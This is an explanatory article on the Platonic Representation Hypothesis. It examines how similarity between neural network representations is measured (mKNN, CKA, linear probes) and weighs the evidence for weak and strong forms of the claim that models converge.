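# Weak and strong forms of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis: are concepts recoverable from every model without being represented identically?

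## The hypothesis, how similarity is measured, and the first evidence

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is a conjecture about artificial neural networks, the layered mathematical functions on which present-day AI systems run. It holds that as networks grow larger and more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way, even when their designs, training data and purposes differ. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed the hypothesis in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* and named it after Plato. They published it as a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, in which they argue for the hypothesis and gather evidence for it but do not claim to prove it.

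The phrase "in the same way" is ambiguous. It could mean that every capable model holds the same information, so that one could tell from any of them whether an input concerns a fruit, an animal or a sentence in French. It could also mean, more strongly, that the models match in how near each input lies to every other. The first can be true of two models without the second, and much of the dispute since 2024 is about which of the two the evidence supports.

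### Representations, kernels and concepts

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer contains many artificial neurons, and each neuron outputs one number. The numbers from one layer, listed in order, form a vector, which one can also picture as an arrow in a space with very many dimensions. That vector is the network's representation of the input at that layer. Huh and colleagues also use "representation" for the function f that assigns a vector to every input.

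A vision model might turn a photograph of an apple into 768 numbers, and a language model might turn the word "apple" into 4,096, with no entry-by-entry correspondence between the two lists. Even two copies of the same network, trained separately, may give their neurons entirely different roles, as Alain and Bengio (2016) point out in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*.

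Researchers therefore compare relations inside each model. Add an orange to the example. One can ask how similar the apple photograph is to the orange photograph according to the vision model, then ask how similar the two words are according to the language model, and compare the answers. Ilia Sucholutsky of New York University calls this "measuring the similarity of similarities" in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026). The formal tool is the kernel:

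K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It is large when the vectors point in similar directions. For a list of n inputs, the kernel is a table with n rows and n columns, one cell for each pair. The table's size doesn't depend on how many neurons a model has, so a model that represents each input with 768 numbers can be compared with one that uses 4,096. On their project page, Huh and colleagues count two representations as the same if their kernels agree for corresponding inputs. The similarity between the words "apple" and "orange" should then roughly equal the similarity between a picture of an apple and a picture of an orange.

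A concept is a property of inputs that a model may encode, such as "is a fruit". Researchers usually look for one with a linear probe, a method introduced by Alain and Bengio that tests whether information about the concept is present at a given point in the network. They collect the network's vectors h for a set of labelled inputs and fit a linear classifier, softmax(Wh + b), to predict the labels. Here W is a table of weights, b is a list of offsets, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For a yes-or-no concept, the classifier simply compares a weighted sum of the entries of h with a threshold. Fitting a probe leaves the network unchanged, and Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in it.

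But "present" has to mean "present in a usable form". A later layer can never contain more information about the input than the layer before it, because it computes everything from that layer. Yet when Alain and Bengio placed probes along ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs, the probe at the input misclassified 99 per cent of validation images and the probe after the last block misclassified 31 per cent. The raw pixels already contained the information needed to classify the images, but no weighted sum could extract it.

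A probe's accuracy can also overstate what a model has learned. In a small network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that layers with random, untrained weights already reduced the probe's error from 8 to 2 per cent. And when a layer has very many neurons, a probe has enough freedom to fit meaningless labels. So a concept counts as recoverable from a model only if a simple probe predicts it on new inputs and does better than controls, such as the same probe on an untrained network.

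Each model gets its own probe, so success with one probe for "fruit" on the vision model and another on the language model doesn't show whether the two kernels are at all similar.

### What the hypothesis claims

According to Huh and colleagues, the internal representations of neural networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality", whatever the training objective, dataset or modality (the type of data, such as images, text or sound). In their account, cameras produce images, X, of a world, Z, and people produce descriptions, Y, of the same world. A real apple can give rise to both a photograph and the word "apple", so a model trained only on photographs and a model trained only on text both have to infer what the apple is like from indirect evidence.

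The hypothesis takes its name from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only through the shadows that objects outside cast on the wall. Here the models are the prisoners and the data streams are the shadows. The hypothesis also holds that, with enough data of enough kinds, models recover better and better representations of the world outside the cave. Isola told Quanta Magazine that language and vision models align because "they're both shadows of the same world".

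Huh and colleagues use "statistical model of reality" to mean a representation of the joint distribution over the events in the world that generate the data. A joint distribution describes how often things happen, separately and together. For example, apples turn up near trees, pies and oranges far more often than near gearboxes. To make the idea exact, they describe an idealised world made up of a sequence of discrete events, which each kind of observation records one-to-one, without loss. They show that certain learners in that world end up with a kernel that measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. They offer this kernel as one candidate for the shared representation and say that other assumptions would yield others.

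The hypothesis claims that models converge on a common representation and that this representation reflects the reality behind the data. Yamini Bansal and colleagues had already described the first claim in 2021 as the "Anna Karenina scenario", after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike. In this scenario, all networks that perform well might represent the world alike. Huh and colleagues add the second claim. Agreement between models trained on the same photographs is weak evidence for it, because the models may only have picked up the same quirks of the collection. Agreement between a model trained only on text and a model trained only on images is harder to explain this way, which is why the comparison between pictures and captions became the best-known part of the paper. Huh and colleagues attribute the convergence to scale, arguing that more tasks, larger models and a built-in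 preference for simple solutions should leave fewer representations for models to end up with.

### Two scores, and what leaves them unchanged

Any score for the similarity of two representations depends on which differences one decides to count. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) write a representation as a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron, then list changes to this matrix that one might regard as harmless. Shuffling the columns only renumbers the neurons. Rotating all the vectors together keeps every distance and angle between inputs, multiplying them all by one number keeps the angles, and adding one constant vector to them all keeps the distances. A general invertible linear map can stretch some directions and squeeze others, so it can change both distances and angles, although one can always undo it.

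Researchers have long disagreed about whether a similarity score should ignore such stretching. Some argue that it should, because the next layer of the network could undo any invertible linear map and leave the output unchanged. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) gives two replies. First, training by gradient descent depends on the relative size of directions, and networks trained from different starting values agree on which directions are large. Second, the paper proves that a score that ignores every invertible linear map gives the same result for all full-rank representations with at least as many neurons as inputs. Such a score could not distinguish between these representations in a test with about a thousand inputs and layers of several thousand neurons.

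Huh and colleagues base their main results on mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN). Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, lay out the procedure. Bring every vector to length one. For each input i, take the k other inputs whose vectors have the largest inner product with its own; call this set A(i) under one model and B(i) under the other. Count the members the two sets share, divide by k, and average over all n inputs:

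mKNN = (1/n) · Σᵢ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

A score of 1 means that each input has the same k neighbours in both models, and 0 means that no input has any of the same neighbours. Unrelated representations score above 0 on average, because two random sets of neighbours sometimes overlap. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) derives their expected score, which is k/(n − 1) for n inputs.

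The main alternative is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues brought into the comparison of networks. Let X and Y be the two matrices, each with its column averages subtracted. In the linear version,

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where the double bars mean: square every entry of the matrix, add them up and take the root. The numerator looks as if it compared neurons with neurons, but it equals the sum, over all pairs of inputs, of one model's kernel entry times the other's. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, accordingly describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between the two centred kernels. It runs from 0 to 1.

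An example with invented numbers shows how the scores behave. A vision model receives pictures of an apple, an orange, a lorry and a bus and represents each with two numbers: (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The first number separates fruit from vehicles. A language model receives the four words and represents them with the same two features, but the first is a third as large and the second three times as large: (1, 3), (1, −3), (−1, 3) and (−1, −3). The apple's nearest neighbour is the orange in the vision model but the lorry in the language model. No input has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so mKNN with k = 1 is 0, and CKA is 288/1312, or about 0.22. Yet a probe can identify fruit from the sign of the first number in both models without error. If the language model had kept the vision model's numbers and only swapped their order, both scores would be 1.

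The two scores can also diverge. If the fruit stay where the vision model has them and the two vehicles are rotated by a quarter turn, to (1, 3) and (−1, 3), every input keeps its nearest neighbour, so mKNN stays at 1. CKA drops to 0.90 because the distances between fruit and vehicles have changed.

| Change to one model's vectors | Distances between inputs | Effect on mKNN | Effect on linear CKA |
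|---|---|---|---|
| Renumber the neurons | unchanged | none | none |
| Rotate or reflect everything | unchanged | none | none |
| Multiply everything by one positive number | all change by the same factor | none | none |
| Add one constant vector to everything | unchanged | can change the score | none |
| Stretch some directions more than others | changed | can change the score | can change the score |
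| Move inputs about but keep every neighbour set | changed | none | can change the score |

The fourth row follows from scaling the vectors to length one, which leaves only their directions, and these depend on where the origin lies. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) found that moving the origin by subtracting each model's average vector before this step consistently raised the agreement between models. They also call CKA a cardinal measure, because it uses the sizes of the similarities, and mKNN an ordinal one, because it uses only their ranking.

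Huh and colleagues chose mKNN after first trying CKA. In an appendix, they report that CKA showed only a "very weak trend of alignment between models", even among models of the same modality. They judged CKA too strict for their purpose because it counts every pair of inputs, and exactly how dissimilar an orange is from Bill Gates may not matter much. To connect the two measures, they built a hybrid that applies the CKA formula only to pairs of mutual neighbours. When k equals the whole sample, the hybrid is the same as CKA. As they lowered k, a clearer trend emerged, with more capable models agreeing more.

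That reason is defensible, but the researchers chose mKNN, the measure their result depends on, after another measure had shown little. mKNN also falls short of their own criterion. Kernels match only if the similarities match for all pairs, and mKNN can be perfect when most of those similarities differ.

### Seventy-eight vision models

For the first experiment, which stays within one modality, Huh and colleagues collected 78 vision models. Seventeen were vision transformers of widely varying size, trained to classify labelled photographs, fill in masked parts of images, match altered views of one image, or match images to captions. Sixty were residual networks, an older design, trained by contrastive learning, which pulls the vectors of related images together and pushes others apart. Their training sets ranged from ordinary photographs to synthetic images. The remaining model was an untrained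 residual network with random weights.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* tested 78 vision models on the 19 classification tasks of the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, which covers natural photographs, specialist images and questions about the structure of a scene. For each task, it fitted a linear probe to each model's representations, using at most 10,000 examples, and counted the task as solved if the model reached at least 80 per cent of the best result among the 78. The paper then grouped the models by performance and computed the average mKNN between models in each group, with k = 10, on 1,000 photographs of places that do not occur in the benchmark.

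Models that solved more tasks had more similar representations. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" plots each model as a point, placing models with similar representations close together. The strong models form a tight cluster, and the weak ones are scattered.

The grades came from linear probes, so the horizontal axis counts the concepts that a linear probe can recover from a model. The vertical axis measures how much models agree on neighbours. Among these 78 models, those with more recoverable concepts also share more of their neighbourhoods, which links two properties that the phrase "in the same way" conflates. This is a correlation in an uneven sample. The transformers are mostly well-known models trained on large collections, and 49 of the 60 trained residual networks are small ResNet-18s. Design, data and competence probably vary together here, and grouping the models by competence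 does not separate the three.

The result for vision models does not depend heavily on the choice of score. The paper recomputed the agreement between them with several other measures, including CKA, and most of the resulting rankings correlated strongly. Across modalities, the results varied more, depending on the measure and on what the vision model had learned to do.

### Pictures against captions

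The second experiment compares vision models with language models, which have no type of input in common. Huh and colleagues therefore used 1,024 Wikipedia images, each paired with its caption. They computed the vision model's kernel from the images and the language model's kernel from the captions, so row 17 in both kernels corresponds to the same image-caption pair. If one pair were a photograph of an apple and the caption "apple", its score would depend on whether the ten images nearest to the photograph are paired with the ten captions nearest to "apple".

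The language models came from three families released in 2022 and 2023: BLOOM, LLaMA and OpenLLaMA. Quanta Magazine counted eleven models in all. The vision models were transformers of several sizes, each trained in one of five ways. DINOv2, for example, learns from images without labels or text. CLIP learns from images paired with captions, so its training includes some language from the start.

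A language model produces one vector for each piece of a caption. To compute the score, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* averages these into a single vector; using only the last one gave no strong signal. It also clips unusually large entries, since transformers tend to have a few neurons with extreme values. Finally, it compares every layer of the vision model with every layer of the language model and keeps the highest score, because nobody knows in advance which layers might match.

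They measured language ability by how well each model predicted ordinary web text, using four million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The better a language model predicted the text, the more its neighbourhoods overlapped with those of the vision models, and the relation was roughly linear. Better vision models also overlapped more with the language models. CLIP, which was trained with captions, scored higher than the models trained without them, as expected. Its score fell after further training on image classification alone.

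*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* also examines whether language models that agree more with vision models do better at tasks that don't involve images. It compares the overlap between language models, including newer families such as Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, and the vision model DINOv2 with the language models' results on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Results on both tests rose with alignment, linearly for HellaSwag, while those for GSM8K stayed low and then climbed steeply. Larger models tend to do better at nearly everything, so these results don't show that agreement with vision helps a model do arithmetic.

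The highest score in the comparison between pictures and captions was 0.16, out of a maximum of 1. With k = 10, this means that the two models shared, on average, between one and two of an input's ten nearest neighbours. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* leaves open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment, with noise making up the rest, or poor alignment "with major differences left to explain".

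For k = 10 and 1,024 inputs, unrelated representations would score about 0.0098 by chance, so 0.16 is about sixteen times the chance level. Gröger and colleagues observe that keeping only the best pair of layers raises the chance level somewhat, because the highest of many chance scores exceeds their average. But this does not raise it to 0.16. They find that the overlap between neighbourhoods across modalities stays significant after correcting for this search, so there is a real similarity for the hypothesis to explain.

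A score of 0.16 is small compared with the 1 that identical representations would score, since more than eight in ten neighbours differ. Koepke and colleagues add that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so a score many times higher than chance is a poor argument for convergence. The score is both well above chance and far below identity. It shows that an image model and a text model share some relations between inputs, but it is far from showing that they share most of them.

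The argument therefore depends more on the trend than on the level, and the trend was measured on one set of 1,024 pairs. Christopher Wolfram of the University of Chicago raised this worry in general terms with Quanta Magazine, saying that a test on one dataset doesn't show what would happen on a stranger one. Isola replied that he finds cases where models do converge more compelling than cases where they may not, because science looks for what is universal. That is a reasonable way to choose what to study, but it seems too generous as a way to weigh evidence for a claim about all capable models, because one well-chosen dataset could then outweigh several that show less convergence.

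### Longer captions and the colour test

Two smaller experiments in the paper bear on what the models share. The first tests whether the scores are lower because captions leave out information that images contain. The one-word caption "apple", for example, omits whether the fruit is red or green, which a photograph shows. Huh and colleagues took images with very detailed descriptions, had a language model condense each description to several lengths, and computed the overlap for each length. Longer captions gave higher scores. Part of the gap below 1 therefore comes from what the captions leave out rather than from how the models arrange things, though the experiment doesn't show how large that part is.

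The colour test addresses the idea that shared statistics of the world explain the agreement between models. The researchers counted how often pairs of pixel colours occur within four pixels of each other in a collection of small photographs, and calculated how much more often each pair occurs than chance would predict. They then found the three-dimensional arrangement of colours that best fit these figures. For language, they put each of 20 colour words into three plain sentences and arranged the words by the distances between their vectors in each of two text models. Each arrangement roughly resembled the standard map of how people perceive colours, with similar hues side by side, and the text models placed orange near red from text alone.

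The demonstration is attractive but modest. It uses only twenty words, and the arrangements are compared by eye after each one is rotated, scaled and flipped to fit the perceptual map as well as possible. Colour also has an unusually simple structure, and "justice" or "Tuesday" would be harder to place.

### The limits that the authors set

The most serious objection that Huh and colleagues discuss is that some information exists in only one modality. A description cannot convey everything about watching a total solar eclipse, nor can a picture convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example they credit to a reviewer. They acknowledge that two models with access to different information cannot arrive at the same representation. Their mathematical argument holds only if every kind of observation preserves all the information about the underlying event, which cameras and captions do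 not do.

They sketch a more careful version of the hypothesis for such cases. If the inputs are rich enough and the models large enough, the representations should become the same. Otherwise, they should agree only up to a limit, which depends on how much information the two kinds of input share and on the capacity of each model. This change is sensible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because a low score can now mean either that the models have not converged or that they have already reached a limit that nobody has measured.

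The evidence covers vision and language, and *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* reports no comparable convergence in robotics, where data are scarce and expensive. The paper restricts its claim to systems that must do well at many tasks, because a system built for one narrow job, such as predicting protein structure, may do best with a shortcut that has little to do with reality at large. It also acknowledges that some of the similarity between models may come from the people who build them. Researchers often aim for human-like performance and favour designs that suit the available chips, and both habits would make models resemble one another even if other forms of intelligence were possible.

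Alexei Efros of the University of California, Berkeley, who has advised three of the paper's four authors, told Quanta Magazine that he thinks they are wrong. He objects that the images and captions in the Wikipedia set contain very similar information by design, whereas most of what people encounter is hard to translate from one medium into another, which is why people visit museums instead of just reading the catalogue. The 2024 results are best read as a starting point for later work. Efros joined Koepke and colleagues in rerunning the comparison with up to 15 million samples instead of 1,024, and the overlap at k = 10 shrank sharply. Gröger and colleagues corrected the similarity scores for chance and found that most of the convergence reported by global measures such as CKA disappeared.

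## Recoverable or identical: the claims stated exactly

Holding the same information and agreeing on every distance are two points on a range of possible meanings of "in the same way." *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that Huh and colleagues' Platonic Representation Hypothesis specifies what to compare and how to compare it, but not which changes to a representation leave it equivalent to the original. The paper argues that until someone specifies this, nobody can say whether the hypothesis is true.

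### Five claims in order of strength

Suppose models A and B receive the same input x and produce vectors f_A(x) and f_B(x). Each claim in the table allows fewer differences between the two models than the claim above it.

| Claim | In symbols | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Separate readers | for each concept c, some simple reader predicts c(x) from f_A(x), and another predicts it from f_B(x) | everything except the presence of the concepts |
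| One linear map | f_B(x) = T·f_A(x) + t, with the same T and t for every input and concept | distances, angles and neighbours |
| Rotation with scaling | f_B(x) = s·Q·f_A(x) + t, where Q only rotates or reflects | the direction of the axes, the overall size and the origin |
| Matching units | f_B(x) = P·f_A(x), where P only renumbers the neurons | the numbering |
| Equal coordinates | f_B(x) = f_A(x) | nothing |

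In the weak form of the hypothesis, a concept can be recovered from every model, using a separate reader for each. In the strong form, a rotation and scaling map one model's representation of the concept onto another's. In practice the equations hold only approximately, and they must hold on inputs not used to fit the reader or the map.

Claiming that one linear map takes model A's vectors to model B's is stronger than claiming that separate linear readers can recover individual concepts. A linear map into B is a stack of linear readers, one for each number in B's vector. If each of those numbers counted as a concept, being able to read every concept of B from A would be the same as having the map. The two claims differ because people test the concepts they can name. Suppose both models encode "is a fruit", but only A encodes how sharp the photograph is. Probes for fruit succeed on both models,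 yet no map can rebuild A's vectors from B's. Where a linear map from A to B does exist, every linear reader for B also gives one for A, because one can apply the map to A's vector and then use B's reader.

A map can also succeed trivially, because a linear map can usually reproduce any target vectors when there are more neurons than inputs. Kornblith and colleagues objected to the same excess of freedom in similarity scores. A map can therefore be tested only on inputs that were not used to fit it.

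Two models' representations match up to rotation and scaling exactly when all their distances agree up to one factor. If the models differ in width, the shorter vectors are first padded with zeros. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) states as a theorem a version of the claim that models match in this way. JEPAs, or joint-embedding predictive architectures, learn by predicting their representation of one view of a scene from another view. The theorem assumes that each modality renders the same underlying state of the world in its own way. If no modality renders two different states identically, and the training objective has only one best solution apart from rotations, then the best encoders for any two modalities differ only by a rotation, which is the same for every state.

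The argument depends mainly on the assumption that there is a single best solution. *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026) argues that this assumption fails in the idealised case where every view completely determines the state. In that case, any function of the state whose outputs are uncorrelated and equally scaled achieves a perfect training score, so two perfectly trained encoders can be orthogonal to each other.

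### Four words in two models

An example with invented numbers separates these claims. Four words vary in two yes-or-no properties, and each model represents a word with two numbers.

| Word | Animal? | French? | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spoon | no | no | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| dog | yes | no | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| cuillère | no | yes | (0, 2) | (0, 1) |
| chien | yes | yes | (1, 2) | (2, 1) |

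Both properties are linearly readable in both models. In A, a word names an animal if its first number exceeds ½ and is French if its second exceeds 1. In B, the thresholds are 1 and ½. One linear map also translates A into B exactly, by doubling the first number and halving the second. In two dimensions, a linear map with an offset can fit any three of the words, but a fit to the fourth is not guaranteed.

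The strong form fails because no rotation with scaling can increase one distance while reducing another. From A to B, the distance between "dog" and "spoon" grows from 1 to 2, while the distance between "dog" and "chien" shrinks from 2 to 1. The best rotation with scaling leaves 36 per cent of the spread in A's vectors unexplained, whereas the linear map leaves none of it unexplained.

The models differ in what they treat as the larger difference. For A it is language, so the nearest neighbour of "dog" is "spoon". For B it is meaning, so the nearest neighbour of "dog" is "chien". The same happens with all four words, and the mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) at k = 1 is therefore 0, below the 1/3 that chance would give. At k = 2 each word has the same two neighbours in both models, and mKNN is 1, where chance would give 2/3. (The neighbours here are nearest by ordinary distance, since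 "spoon" at (0, 0) has no direction. If one subtracts each model's average vector first, all eight vectors have the same length and the usual procedure finds the same neighbours.)

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) falls in between. After centring, the squares of A's two columns sum to 1 and 4, and those of B's to 4 and 1. The products of matching columns sum to 2 and 2. So

CKA = (2² + 2²) / (√17 · √17) = 8/17 ≈ 0.47

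Both models contain exactly the same information about the same two concepts, but a reader who saw mKNN at only one value of k would conclude that they have nothing in common if k = 1 and that they are identical if k = 2.

The example also shows that matching neurons imply the strong form only if they match in scale as well. The first neuron of A and the first neuron of B rise and fall together perfectly, so matching neurons by correlation would give a perfect one-to-one match. But each neuron is stretched by its own factor, so the distances still disagree. The same holds for the entries of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary. Both models could have one entry for "animal" and one for "French", each active for the same words in A as in B but different in length between the two models.

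### Why equal coordinates is not a serious candidate

Models of different widths cannot have equal coordinates. Even when the widths match, nothing in training favors one numbering of the neurons over another, because renumbering them along with their connections doesn't change what the network computes.

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how far different models' vectors for the same text are from being equal. As a baseline for their translation method, they searched for one model's vector for a text, unchanged, among another model's vectors. All five models in this comparison turn a text into a single vector of 768 numbers. For most pairs of models, the cosine between the two vectors for the same text was between −0.03 and 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The correct match ranked around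 4,100th out of 8,192, about where a random ordering would put it.

The exceptions were pairs among three models, GTE, Stella and E5. For these pairs, cosines ranged from 0.38 to 0.68 and the correct match almost always ranked first. All three models use the older language model BERT as their backbone, which is a more likely explanation for their similarity than convergence.

The hypothesis does not require models to have identical representations either. *Reality and Practice* accepts the evidence of convergence but disputes the Platonic framing. It points out that the mathematics behind the hypothesis is purely relational, since it compares only kernels.

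### Why a reader needs limits

At the other end of the range, where the reader may be any function, the separate readers claim is empty. Suppose a network is injective, meaning it never gives two different inputs the same vector. Then one can, in principle, work back from each vector to its input and look up whether the input has a given property. Every concept is therefore recoverable from that network, including concepts it doesn't use, even if the network is untrained.

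In the four-word example, the property "is either an animal or French, but not both" holds for "dog" and "cuillère", which sit at opposite corners of a rectangle in both models. No straight line separates these two words from the other two, so a linear reader cannot recover the property, although a four-line lookup table can. As with the raw pixels in Alain and Bengio's test, the information is present but not in a form that a simple reader can use.

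Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to check whether a probe is simple enough. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every sentence. A probe can predict these labels in new sentences only by recognising each word and remembering its label. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

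A linear probe on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, matched annotators' part-of-speech labels for 97.2 per cent of words, choosing from 45 labels. It scored 71.2 per cent on random labels, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons scored 97.3 per cent on the real labels and 92.8 per cent on the random ones, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. It was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real labels, but far better at memorising random ones. On another task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on the control than on the real labels.

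Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes, did not reliably increase selectivity. Shrinking the probe's hidden layer to ten neurons raised selectivity on part-of-speech tagging to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy.

Hewitt and Liang's comparison of two layers matters more for the weak form. Linear probes labelled parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but selectivity was higher in the second layer (31.4 points against 26.0). They suggest that the first layer makes word identity easier to read, which helps a probe memorise. Two models could differ in the same way, so the model with higher probe accuracy need not encode the concept better.

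Control tasks have weaknesses too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that reads a language model through prompts. The method scored 74.48 per cent on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. This gap would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggest the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that a representation cannot help with random labels. That assumption looks doubtful whenever a representation makes words easy to tell apart. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes replacing accuracy with the length of the message needed to convey the labels to someone who already has the representations. This measure reflects the effort of learning a concept as well as the errors.

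More recent controls target the specific shortcut that researchers suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which of a model's internal states will work when transplanted. States from early in a chain of reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well just by distinguishing early states from late ones. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1, the probes still beat this control in all 50 cases in the main analysis, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. *Refit the Probe* (2026) tests probes on small networks that track whether a count is even. Its probes were at least 99.97 per cent accurate, while probes with shuffled labels stayed within 0.2 points of 50 per cent.

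A claim that two models have both learned a concept needs both a random-label control and a comparison with an untrained network. The untrained network shows how much of the result doesn't come from training.

### What similarity scores imply about readers

Similarity scores and probes look like separate kinds of evidence, but some scores are averages over probes. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, prove this for several common measures. Let X be the table of one model's vectors for M inputs, with column averages subtracted, and let z be a list of target values, one for each input. The best linear reader w maximises

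(1/M)·zᵀXw − ½·wᵀGw

The first term rewards agreement between the reader's output Xw and the target. The second penalizes the weights, and the matrix G sets the penalty. Harvey and colleagues fit such a reader to each of the two models, take the inner product of the two outputs, and average it over random targets whose values are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If G penalizes every weight equally, the average is linear CKA after dividing by the size of each model's own outputs. If G instead penalizes the size of the reader's output, the result is a canonical correlation analysis (CCA) score, which is unchanged by invertible linear maps.

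This explains the 8/17 in the four-word example. In A, the French direction has four times the variance of the animal direction. For a target that gives equal weight to "animal" and "French", a reader penalized for the size of its weights therefore responds four times as strongly to French. In B the proportions are reversed, so the two outputs are proportional to (1, 4) and (4, 1), with cosine 8/17. If the penalty is on the size of the output instead, reading a small direction is penalized no more than reading a large one. Both readers then return (1, 1), and the CCA score is 1. For "animal" alone, the two readers give proportional outputs under either penalty.

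A middling CKA score can thus mean that two models encode the same concepts but make different ones easy to read. A high score doesn't guarantee that they encode the same concepts, either. Suppose A encodes two independent, equally balanced properties, one at a tenth of the other's scale, and B encodes only the larger. CKA is then above 0.9999, although B lacks one of A's two concepts. This happens because CKA averages over arbitrary targets and directions of large variance dominate the average, while a concept that matters to people may lie in a direction of small variance.

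Harvey and colleagues also connect readers with the strong form, through the Procrustes distance. This is the distance that remains between two sets of vectors after the best rotation. Let P be this distance for suitably normalised representations of equal total size, and let E be the average squared difference between the outputs of the two models' best readers. Then

P⁴/R ≤ E ≤ (4P² − P⁴)/R

Here R is roughly the number of dimensions in which the two normalised kernels differ. If P is zero, E is too, so models that match up to rotation have readers that agree. But a small E limits P only weakly when R is large. An average disagreement of E = 0.01 means P is below 0.38 if R is 2, but only below 1 if R is 100, and P can't exceed 1.41 in any case. Two models' readers can therefore agree closely on average while the models' shapes remain far apart. The proof covers linear regression but not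 classifiers, and it does not cover the measure mKNN.

### Other uses of "strong" and "weak"

The terms "weak" and "strong" were already used in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what networks compute. An older "universality hypothesis" held that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits, which are sets of connected features that each carry out part of a computation. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) split this hypothesis into two forms. Under strong universality, the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways, while under weak universality, the models follow common principles but each implements them somewhat arbitrarily.

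Their evidence came from small networks that learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group. One task was to name the single rearrangement of five objects that has the same effect as two successive ones. The networks consistently learned to turn each rearrangement into matrices, multiply these, and read the answer off the product. But several basic families of matrices can be used for this, and the networks varied considerably in which families they learned, how many, and in what order. The network the researchers studied most closely used two of the six non-trivial families, one of which records only whether a rearrangement is even or odd. The researchers regard these results as compelling evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

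Weak universality in this sense does not even guarantee that a concept can be read from each network with its own linear probe. The basic families are orthogonal to one another, so if a network's input vectors leave out the even-or-odd family, no linear probe can read "is even" from those vectors, although the network may combine rearrangements without error. If two networks used entirely different families, there would be no useful linear map between their input vectors.

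Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define the two forms differently in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They define weak universality as models converging on the same algorithms, and strong universality as the representations themselves approaching a canonical form. They count recurring features and circuits as support for the weak claim, whereas for Chughtai and colleagues the strong claim is that the same features and circuits appear in every model. The same finding could therefore be cited as evidence for "strong" universality in one paper and "weak" universality in another.

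In their Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis, Jha and colleagues conjecture that networks with the same objective and modality, but different data and architectures, converge to a universal space in which one can learn to translate between them without any paired examples. This is narrower than the original hypothesis, which crosses modalities, and logically independent of this report's strong form. Translation can succeed without distances agreeing, because the translator is non-linear, and it can fail even when they agree, as the four-word example shows. A's points form a rectangle, and flipping it left to right leaves the same four positions occupied but swaps every animal with a non-animal. Without at least one known pair, a method cannot distinguish the flipped version from the original by the positions. Real collections of texts are much less symmetrical, which gives a method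 without pairs some information for matching them.

Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, offer yet another pair of definitions, based on how the data arise. They assume a shared "platonic" space X of points, each a list of K numbers. A generator gᵢ turns every point into an observation of some kind, such as an image or a text, and a model φᵢ turns the observation into a vector. The hypothesis then says that for every such model some further map ψᵢ gets back to the starting point:

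ψᵢ(φᵢ(gᵢ(x))) = x for every x in X

They call this element-by-element version the strong hypothesis. Their weak hypothesis is only that the models' points have the same distribution in the shared space, regardless of which point belongs to which input. The strong hypothesis implies the weak one, but not vice versa.

The four-word example shows how different these are. Swapping the two numbers in each of A's vectors makes its four points coincide exactly with B's, so the two distributions are identical. But "dog" is now where B has "cuillère", and vice versa. Swapping two coordinates is a reflection, which preserves every distance within A, so the mistake can't be detected from A's shape alone.

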